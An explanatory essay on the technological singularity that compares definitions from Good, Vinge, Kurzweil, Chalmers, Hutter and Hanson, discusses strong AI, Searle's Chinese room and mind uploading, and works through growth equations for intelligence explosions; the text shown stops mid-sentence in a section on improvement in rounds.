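# The technological singularity, strong AI and mind uploading

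## Strong AI, self-improvement and mind uploading in brief

The technological singularity is the idea that technical progress will become so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition, usually because machines have begun to improve machines. In the best-known version, set out in 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), traces the word "singularity" to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1983. Writers have since used it in several senses.

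Discussions of the singularity often involve strong AI, recursive self-improvement and mind uploading. The definitions of these three ideas don't imply that any one leads to another, or that they must happen in a particular order. Popular accounts tend to present them as a sequence in which someone builds a machine as intelligent as a person, the machine rebuilds itself overnight, and people move into computers.

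### Strong AI

Strong AI is a machine with general intellectual ability at or above the human level. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is superhuman at the game but is not strong AI because it can do nothing else. A strong AI could, like a competent new colleague, handle the accounts one week, learn the company's contracts the next, and then work out why deliveries keep arriving late.

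Most researchers now prefer the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to strong AI. The two terms have long been used together. *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), a reaction to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, lists both among its keywords.

Definitions differ slightly on how capable a system must be. Chalmers requires it to be at least as intelligent as an average human. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, require roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They note that current systems already outperform people at many things and fall short at others, so the first system to reach the median on *most* tasks will be superhuman at many of them. "Human-level" AI therefore won't have a human's profile of strengths, and when it arrives depends mainly on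 how fast AI improves at the tasks where it still falls short.

All of this assumes that one can compare intelligence across very different systems. Chalmers grants that someone might deny this, but adopts it as a simplifying assumption. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, and that neither discusses it at any length. Genewein and colleagues use a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. They use this score, without trying to calculate it for real systems, to argue that intelligence forms a continuum on which rough landmarks are good enough.

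In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. AI systems also do long stretches of ordinary work. Genewein and colleagues cite the translation of a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In June, however, Claude was still far behind skilled people in judging which goals to pursue, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

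### Searle's sense of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in a different sense. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) defines it as the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and contrasts it with "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind. Searle accepted weak AI but argued against strong AI.

John Searle's target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A reader can tell that he didn't eat it, although no sentence states this, and Schank's program could draw similar conclusions. Some people took this to show that the machine understood the story.

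Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in more Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes shapes back. Unknown to him, the incoming shapes are stories and questions, and the shapes he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running the right program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

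Critics replied that the whole system (man, rules and scratch paper) understands Chinese, even if the man alone doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word. Others proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes in the same pattern as the neurons. Chinese answers would come out, but he argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand them. Searle thought machines could think, because brains are machines that think, but he held that brains do so through causal powers that a program alone doesn't supply.

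A system could be strong AI in either the general sense or Searle's sense without being strong AI in the other. A computer might do every office job in the country without understanding anything, which would make it strong AI in the general sense only. A program that literally had the beliefs of a dog would satisfy Searle's definition, even though it couldn't do work such as accounting. For his argument about the singularity, Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. That seems right, since a singularity could still happen even if Searle's argument were entirely sound. His argument matters far more for uploading, where people care whether the upload would be conscious.

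### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an example, but AlphaGo is not because it excels in only one domain.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far it must exceed human intelligence. Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "superintelligence", or AI++, for AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues instead compare the machine with an organisation. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. Such a system would, for example, do by itself in one year what the whole field of cancer biology would otherwise have done in a decade. They limit the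 human experts to the technology of 2010, because with better tools the humans could win by building a superintelligence first and handing it the problem.

Under Chalmers's definition, a mind that only runs faster has not become more intelligent, whereas Genewein and colleagues make speed part of their test.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the repeated use of AI systems to build better AI systems, at any speed and with or without human help. Suppose an AI agent rewrites the software that a laboratory uses to train its models, so that training costs half as much. The laboratory spends the savings on training a better model. That model finds savings the old one missed, and the laboratory repeats the process.

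*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the self-improvement loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The word "self" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a single program editing its own code. The loop is recursive because each round's improvements add to the capacity for the next round. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this condition to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose "seed AI" would improve its ability to improve, not just its performance at some task. A chatbot that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and corrects it has improved the answer but not its ability to make further improvements. People also call this self-improvement, along with several other practices, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) proposes classifying them all by what the system improves and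 how far humans remain in the loop.

Some writers keep the term for the far end of that scale. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Genewein and colleagues apply it more widely and hold that weak loops are already running, for instance where AI helps to design computer chips. These two statements don't conflict, because they rest on different definitions of the term.

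Recursive self-improvement does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by repeatedly improving its own neural network. The network guided a search for good moves, the search found better moves than the network would have found alone, and training on those moves improved the network. AlphaZero became superhuman at these games, but Genewein and colleagues note that its gains then levelled off.

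### Whole brain emulation and mind uploading

Whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Sandberg (2013) describes the basic method as scanning the brain's structure in detail and building a faithful software model from the scan. Engineers could copy intelligence this way without understanding it. Mind uploading is whole brain emulation of a particular person, with the aim or claim that the person's mind continues in the model. Chalmers (2014) describes three possible methods in *Mind Uploading*. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, and record the neurons and their connections layer by layer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no biological neurons remain. Nondestructive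 uploading would use a scanner fine enough to record the working brain from outside, though Chalmers did not expect such a machine soon.

The claim that the mind *continues* goes well beyond engineering, because it assumes that the upload would be conscious and that it would be the same person. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Chalmers thinks the upload would be conscious. He argues that if someone's neurons were replaced one at a time with perfect substitutes, and the person behaved normally throughout, it is hard to believe that consciousness would vanish at a particular neuron or fade without the person noticing. Searle's water pipe example supports the opposite view. Whether the upload would be the same person is a separate question. If a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, there are then two Daves, one biological and one digital, and most people would say that the biological one is Dave.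 It is not obvious why destroying the biological one should turn the digital one into him. Chalmers leans towards optimism on this question but admits that he would hesitate before going through with the procedure.

### Two questions that writers run together

Müller summarises the usual story about the singularity. AI research reaches systems with a human level of intelligence, those systems can develop others that surpass it, and the new systems quickly improve themselves or build still better ones. The story moves so smoothly that two questions look like one:

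- Is rapid self-improvement needed to reach strong AI?
- Must strong AI, once somebody has reached it, bring rapid self-improvement?

Learning to read shows how the answers can differ. A child can learn to read with a patient adult and a year or two of practice, without teaching herself from books. Once she can read, she can teach herself from books and may learn much faster, though many people who read well never open a textbook. Self-teaching often follows learning to read but isn't required for it. A car with a flat battery has the opposite pattern. Somebody has to push it up to speed to start the engine, but once the engine is running, the car can idle at the kerb.

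Human researchers might reach strong AI through ordinary work at an ordinary pace. Chalmers's argument separates this step from what the machines would do next. His three premises are that there will be AI of at least human level; that if there is, AI beyond any human will follow soon after; and that if that happens, superintelligence will follow soon after. One of his arguments for the first premise is that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, which does not require one machine to improve another. Someone can accept the first premise while rejecting either of the others.

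Superintelligence may not need recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues count as one of four possible routes from human-level AI. The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large collectives of AI agents that achieve together what no single agent could. They expect that several routes may operate at once, and think that self-improvement could fizzle out.

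The meaning of "rapid" also matters. Chalmers stipulates, to be on the safe side, that "soon after" means within decades. He thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, and mentions that some people would say days for the last step. Two people could therefore both answer yes to the second question even if one expects the transition to take decades and the other expects it to take days.

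## What writers mean by the singularity

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turning point in technology is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of one of the century's leading mathematicians. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. These changes seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

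That sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation, and it doesn't make clear which of the two men used the word, though later writers usually quote it as von Neumann's own statement. It gives no date or definition and doesn't mention intelligent machines. Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics an essential singularity is a point at which a function has no limit, finite or infinite. Nothing in the obituary shows that either man meant the term that precisely.

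The idea that progress is speeding up towards some limit is older than the term "singularity". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find it in the work of the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity".

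### Good's machine

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, inferred that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from it, and predicted that people would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century.

Good's forecast was wrong, but that doesn't affect his inference about what would happen if the machine existed, whenever that might be. He was more confident that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion than that it would be built.

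Good had used the image before, in a 1959 report quoted on the website Stafforini. He wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. He thought people would no longer need to work, and the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural circuit. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the machines after it, and he declined to guess what principles those would use. Vernor Vinge later based his definition of the singularity on this kind of inability to predict what comes after.

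### Vinge's black hole

Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first published writing about the singularity. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes its central passage, in which Vinge predicts that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point that people could not see past, just as they cannot see into "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

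The singularity is the centre of a black hole, where the density of matter becomes infinite according to the standard theory. Around it is the event horizon, the boundary from inside which no light can escape. An essay from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as writing that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity. Vinge borrowed only this failure of prediction from physics. He told *Wired* in a 1995 interview, archived by Elon University, that he used the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

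The full argument came in a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". That is the definition. The cause, he argues, will be the creation of minds greater than ours, and he lists four ways in which it could come about:

- computers become superhumanly intelligent
- a large computer network "wakes up", together with its users
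- people become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman
- biologists find ways to improve the human brain

AI is therefore only one route, and Vinge thought that improving people with the help of computers was probably an easier one.

He also explained why change should then speed up. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can test a plan in their heads before acting on it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such tests even faster would outpace us as we outpace animals, and they could use some of that speed to make more minds.

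Vinge forecast that this would happen within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. He also described what he expected to see if he was wrong. Hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. People would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever wake up, and the period would look like both a golden age and the end of progress.

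Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He noted that von Neumann, in Ulam's account, seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, and said that without superhuman minds we would get more technical riches than we could absorb. He also thought the most interesting cases would require more than speed. He called a human-equivalent mind that simply runs faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

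### Kurzweil's curve

Vinge's singularity depends on what kind of mind is at work, while Ray Kurzweil's, at least in his earlier book, depends on how fast technology is changing. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly.

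Kurzweil bases the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in technology helps to produce the next. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. By his reckoning, the twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. The twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

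On a graph, this growth eventually looks almost vertical. Kurzweil adds that the growth rates stay finite, and that the apparent break in history is how things will look to people who haven't enhanced their own minds.

Kurzweil bases his date for the singularity, 2045, on the price of computing. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page on his book by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the calculation. He expects that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's purchases will then add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, when he places the singularity, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so each year's purchases will add a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

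AI Impacts objects that the threshold looks arbitrary. If adding computing power equal to that of the entire human race every year doesn't transform civilisation in the early 2030s, it isn't clear why the threshold should be a billion times as much. The billion might serve as an upper limit, by which something dramatic should have happened. But the singularity is defined as a transformation of human life, and the calculation only estimates the amount of hardware. Kurzweil himself says that hardware isn't enough without the right software, which he expected researchers to get by studying the brain.

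In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the date but described the event differently. By the singularity he now means a merger with AI, in which people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. The earlier book had included this merger as the culmination of the process, but it defined the singularity by the pace of change. Kurzweil also says he uses the word as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our present intelligence. That sounds like Vinge, except that Kurzweil expects people to improve their own minds quickly enough to keep up with the change.

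### Three schools and their strong claims

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer behind the "seed AI" idea, sorted them into schools. Yudkowsky (2007) gives each school a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up further technological progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that let us predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

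Vinge's school is the *prediction horizon*, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon. Human brains have produced all progress so far. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on those brains, making the future different in kind from the present and far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Similarly, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move next.

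Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the *intelligence explosion* school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a runaway nuclear chain reaction, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit. If the average were 0.9, a hundred improvements would lead to ninety more, then eighty-one, and the process would die out.

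One can easily believe all three core claims together: that change is speeding up, that it will eventually produce minds better than ours, and that those minds will help to make the next ones. The strong claims are harder to combine. Suppose that someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099, and that superhuman AI arrives before then. Yudkowsky points out that this forecast contradicts both of the other schools. If the prediction horizon is real, nobody today can predict what the minds designing those computers will do. If an intelligence explosion occurs, progress will stop following Moore's law, because researchers made of transistors will replace researchers made of much slower neurons.

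The other two strong claims are also hard to reconcile. The prediction that intelligence will surge until it approaches the limits of physics is a fairly specific one about a world controlled by superhuman minds, and the other claim is that such a world can't be predicted.

Of the three strong claims, absolute unpredictability seems the hardest to defend. A beginner can't predict Deep Blue's moves but can confidently predict that it will win. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a contributor similarly argues that ants can predict some human behaviour without coming close to understanding human thought, and that we might do the same with our successors. Vinge himself didn't keep to the absolute version. In his 1993 paper, he says that the minds of the new era will communicate at very high bandwidths, and that pieces of a self will be copied and merged. This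 leaves a weaker claim, that we couldn't predict the details but might be able to predict the broad outlines.

Yudkowsky judges whether a definition is worth having by asking whether anything follows from it. An older definition, from a group of technological optimists called the Extropians, puts the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Such a moment might well exist, but Yudkowsky asks what would make it interesting, apart from having a name.

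### Chalmers, Hutter and Hanson

Three academic definitions are narrower than the schools.

In his reply to critics of his 2010 paper, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. This is the intelligence explosion again, with the explicit conditions that the rise must be rapid and that the systems themselves must drive it. He says that most science fiction that people cite as a forerunner is only about greater-than-human intelligence, which "falls short of a full singularity". He is also somewhat disappointed that later discussions dropped an idea that had first fascinated him, that all of human history might converge on a single point.

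The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who replied to Chalmers's paper, stays closest to the mathematical meaning. He defines a singularity as infinite change, in finite time, of an observable quantity such as the number of computations the world performs each second. Kurzweil's singularity does not meet this definition because, by his own account, its growth rates stay finite.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson divides history into eras, each with its own fairly steady growth rate. Over about two million years of hunting and gathering, the population rose from some 10,000 protohumans to about four million modern humans, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. About 10,000 years ago some people began to farm, and the farming population doubled about every 900 years. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years.

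On this view, a singularity is a jump from one steady growth rate to a much faster one, and at least two have already happened. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. The Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, notes in *singularity part 2* that the industrial economy has now lasted for about as many doublings as the farming economy did, so another jump could come this century if the pattern holds. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for such a pattern.

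In a passage that the economics site Econlib (2008) quotes, Hanson expects the world economy to double in between a week and a month if the next jump were of similar size. His own factors give a slower result, since fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. Even an economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year.

Hanson's definition doesn't mention intelligence. Machines could cause a jump, as farming and industry did before. A jump also needn't make the future incomprehensible. In Overcoming Bias' *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson imagines that over the next 300 years our descendants gradually become more capable and live faster lives, until as much has changed as in the last 100,000 years. If the only difference is that civilisation runs faster, he argues, they could deal with conflicts between generations much as our ancestors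 did, only with less time between events.

### One future, several verdicts

Suppose that in 2030 a company builds an AI system that does any desk job as well as a typical employee. Customers put millions of copies to work, and progress becomes twice as fast. Research that would have taken ten years takes five, and the world economy doubles every seven and a half years instead of every fifteen. The pace then holds steady, and AI systems stay at about the human level. Has a singularity happened?

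| Whose definition | What it requires | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him | Ever faster progress towards a point past which human life can't go on as before | Probably not, because the speeding up has stopped |
| Good and Chalmers (intelligence explosion) | Each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, up to superintelligence | No |
| Vinge (prediction horizon) | Minds greater than ours shape events, and our models fail | No |
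| Kurzweil in 2005 (accelerating change) | Change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly | Deep enough, perhaps, but not fast enough |
| Kurzweil in 2024 | People merge with AI and greatly expand their own intelligence | No |
| Hutter | Infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time | No |
| Hanson | The economy jumps to a much faster steady growth rate | The right kind of event, but very small |

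Strong AI has arrived in this story, but none of the writers listed would clearly have to call it a singularity. Hanson's account fits best. The economy has moved to a faster growth rate and stayed there, as he describes, but the rate has only doubled, while the two past jumps he cites were 60-fold and 250-fold. Whether a doubling counts depends on how large a jump has to be, and he has only those two cases from which to judge.

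Kurzweil expects the rate of progress to double every decade anyway. If it doubled once and then stayed constant, it would fall behind his prediction within twenty years and be only a quarter of the predicted rate after thirty. By his measure, the arrival of human-level AI would have marked the end of acceleration. Yet machines that can do every desk job might well transform human life irreversibly, which is the other half of his definition. He assumes that rapid acceleration and deep change will come together, but in this case deep change could occur without continued acceleration.

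In a variation of this scenario, AI doesn't stay at the human level. Progress continues at its steady doubled pace, and by 2060 the best systems are somewhat more intelligent than any person. This meets Vinge's essential condition, although he would be surprised that progress hadn't sped up again. It doesn't meet Chalmers's condition, because there has been no rapid climb to superintelligence in which each generation of AI builds the next. Two people using these different definitions could therefore agree about every event between 2030 and 2060 and still disagree about whether the singularity had come.

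### How people use the word now

In everyday use, the word is looser than any of these definitions. According to a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, its meaning ranges from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The doubled pace of the 2030s would clearly qualify under the first of these senses.

Some heads of AI companies have adopted the black hole comparison. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in February 2025: "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

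These remarks sound like Vinge, but the meaning has shifted. Vinge used the black hole as an image of something we can't see into. An event horizon is also a point of no return. A traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual on crossing the horizon, but couldn't turn back. Klainerman reads the two remarks in this second sense, and takes the threshold to be an AI system that can improve itself without human help. He doubts that anybody has built one.

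Altman's second clause supports that reading. AI researchers usually call the climb from human-level AI to something far beyond it "takeoff", so Altman was claiming that an intelligence explosion, or at least a gentle one, had begun and would not reverse. Musk's sentence is too short to tell whether he meant that we are about to lose the ability to foresee events or the ability to stop them.

In July 2026 Altman said the singularity was under way, and described it as part of one continuing exponential with no single tipping point. This matches Kurzweil's use of the term to mean accelerating change. It is hard to reconcile with the event horizon metaphor of a year earlier, because a smooth exponential has no boundary to cross.

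## Which kinds of growth reach a singularity

An exponential curve never becomes vertical, however steep it looks on a graph. Hutter's definition requires a quantity to become infinite by a fixed date, so it has to grow faster than exponentially. Even then, some quantities remain finite at every date. Whether growth reaches infinity by a fixed date depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next and how quickly improvements can follow each other.

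### One equation

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from the same equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI systems, measured on some scale, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much today's capability contributes to further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples the rate, and if r is ½, it multiplies the rate by only about 1.4.

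Suppose that A starts at 1, that k is 1, and that we measure time in years.

| Time (years) | A if r = ½ | A if r = 1 | A if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |

With r = ½, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)², which grows more slowly than an exponential. With r = 1, it is the exponential e^t. With r = 2, it is the hyperbola 1/(1 − t), whose denominator reaches zero at t = 1. The hyperbola has a finite-time singularity there, because A passes every finite level before the year is over.

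With r = 1, every doubling takes about eight months. With r = ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With r = 2, the first doubling takes half a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one year.

The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any exponent above 1 is enough to produce a singularity, although a smaller exponent postpones it. From the same starting point, an exponent of 1.1 gives a singularity after ten years and 1.01 gives one after a hundred.

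In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) isn't sure anyone working on these models believes that capability will become infinite. The usual claim is that a hyperbola describes part of the growth better than an exponential. Some effect that the equation leaves out must then take over before the singularity date.

### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models derive r from an economic theory of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is:

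dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's theory, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

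With a fixed number of human researchers, the growing difficulty of finding ideas keeps growth below exponential. Ord explains how AI could change this. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. The modellers let A stand for that efficiency, so L = CA. Putting CA in place of L brings in a second power of A, and the exponents add up:

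r = 1 + λ − β

If computing power stays constant, efficiency reaches a finite-time singularity whenever λ is greater than β, that is, when extra labour helps research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas hurts it.

Small changes in the estimates can determine whether the model produces a singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a recent working paper. These values give r = 1.39, which produces a singularity. A λ above 1 means that doubling the labour more than doubles progress. Ord's version of the theory caps λ at 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. With λ = 1 and the same β, r falls to 0.99 and the singularity disappears.

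Researchers often report the ratio λ/β instead, which has the same threshold of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, puts the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that software progress will keep accelerating, at least for a while, once AI has taken over the research.

These models describe growing efficiency, which Ord calls a "labour explosion" because it isn't strictly an *intelligence* explosion. The same computers do the work of more and more AI researchers, but each researcher is no more intelligent than before. Ord regards this as a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

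### Faster than exponential but never infinite

As long as the equation has the form kA^r, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. Consider instead:

dA/dt = A log A

The logarithm rises with A, though very slowly, so growth is faster than exponential. Moravec solved a similar equation, with growth rate A(1 + log A), that can start from A = 1. A is about 5.6 after one year, about 600 after two, and about 194 million after three, when the plain exponential has reached only 20. But A is still finite at every date.

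Growth reaches a singularity if capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If capability A grows at the rate f(A), a small step dA takes dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the total is exactly one year. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite. Starting from A = 2, successive doublings take about 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years, shrinking roughly like the series ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit even though its terms approach zero.

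Kurzweil argued for this kind of growth in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord cites. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers. If each researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of A, because there are more colleagues whose results they can use, their combined output is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil thought computing had already followed such a curve, and he doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

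Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way. Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back, at t = 1. The range becomes much wider once the model includes how long each round of improvement lasts.

### Doublings that add up to four years

One well-known argument for a finite-time singularity starts with computers that double in speed every two years. Suppose that AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. Together, the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time the computers would be infinitely fast.

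Ord credits the argument to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, and Eliezer Yudkowsky restated it in a 1996 essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. The blogger Laurel Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes a version that uses the processing power of the human brain to put the date at 2021. Yudkowsky had already explained in a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Yudkowsky, 1998), that he meant the argument as an illustration of positive feedback, not a forecast, and that nothing justified extending the doublings for ever. He added that the argument left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and the possibility that AI systems would become more intelligent as well as faster.

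The original model, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more complicated. It starts when $100 million can buy AI systems with the combined capacity of all computer scientists, which he estimated would happen around 2025. The price of computing would then be halving every four years. From that point, a fixed annual budget would buy artificial computer scientists, who would help the human ones bring the price down. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve every two years, and it would fall even faster as their number grew.

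In Solomonoff's equations, the community of computer scientists becomes infinite after about 4.6 years on a budget of $100 million a year, 11 years on $10 million, and 21.5 years on $1 million. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

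In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), computers produce knowledge, and knowledge makes computers faster. Whether this leads to a singularity depends on how much each discovery adds to computer speed. If every discovery multiplies speed, there is a singularity, but Moravec thought this too optimistic, since discoveries often make earlier ones obsolete. If speed rises only in proportion to total knowledge, growth is exponential, as in the earlier case r = 1. If it rises with the square of knowledge, there is again a singularity, as in the case r = 2.

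All these models depend on the researchers themselves speeding up. In a thought experiment from the essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, engineers at the chipmaker Intel receive computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they can use the machines but can't learn how they work. It seems very unlikely that chips would then start doubling in power every 1.8 months. The engineers would have better tools, but they would still think, hold meetings and wait for test results at the usual speed.

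### Improvement in rounds

The equations above treat progress as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, engineers must make a chip before anyone can use it, and a company must train a model before the model can do research. Ord calls the time taken by one full round of improvement the *generation time*, and accounting for it changes the conditions for a singularity.

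The equation with r = 2 gave an infinite result after one year. If improvement instead happens once a year, each round adds A² to A. Capability starts at 1 and goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of years. When every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before a given date, and each adds a finite amount.

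A singularity is possible only if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that, when progress comes in rounds, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

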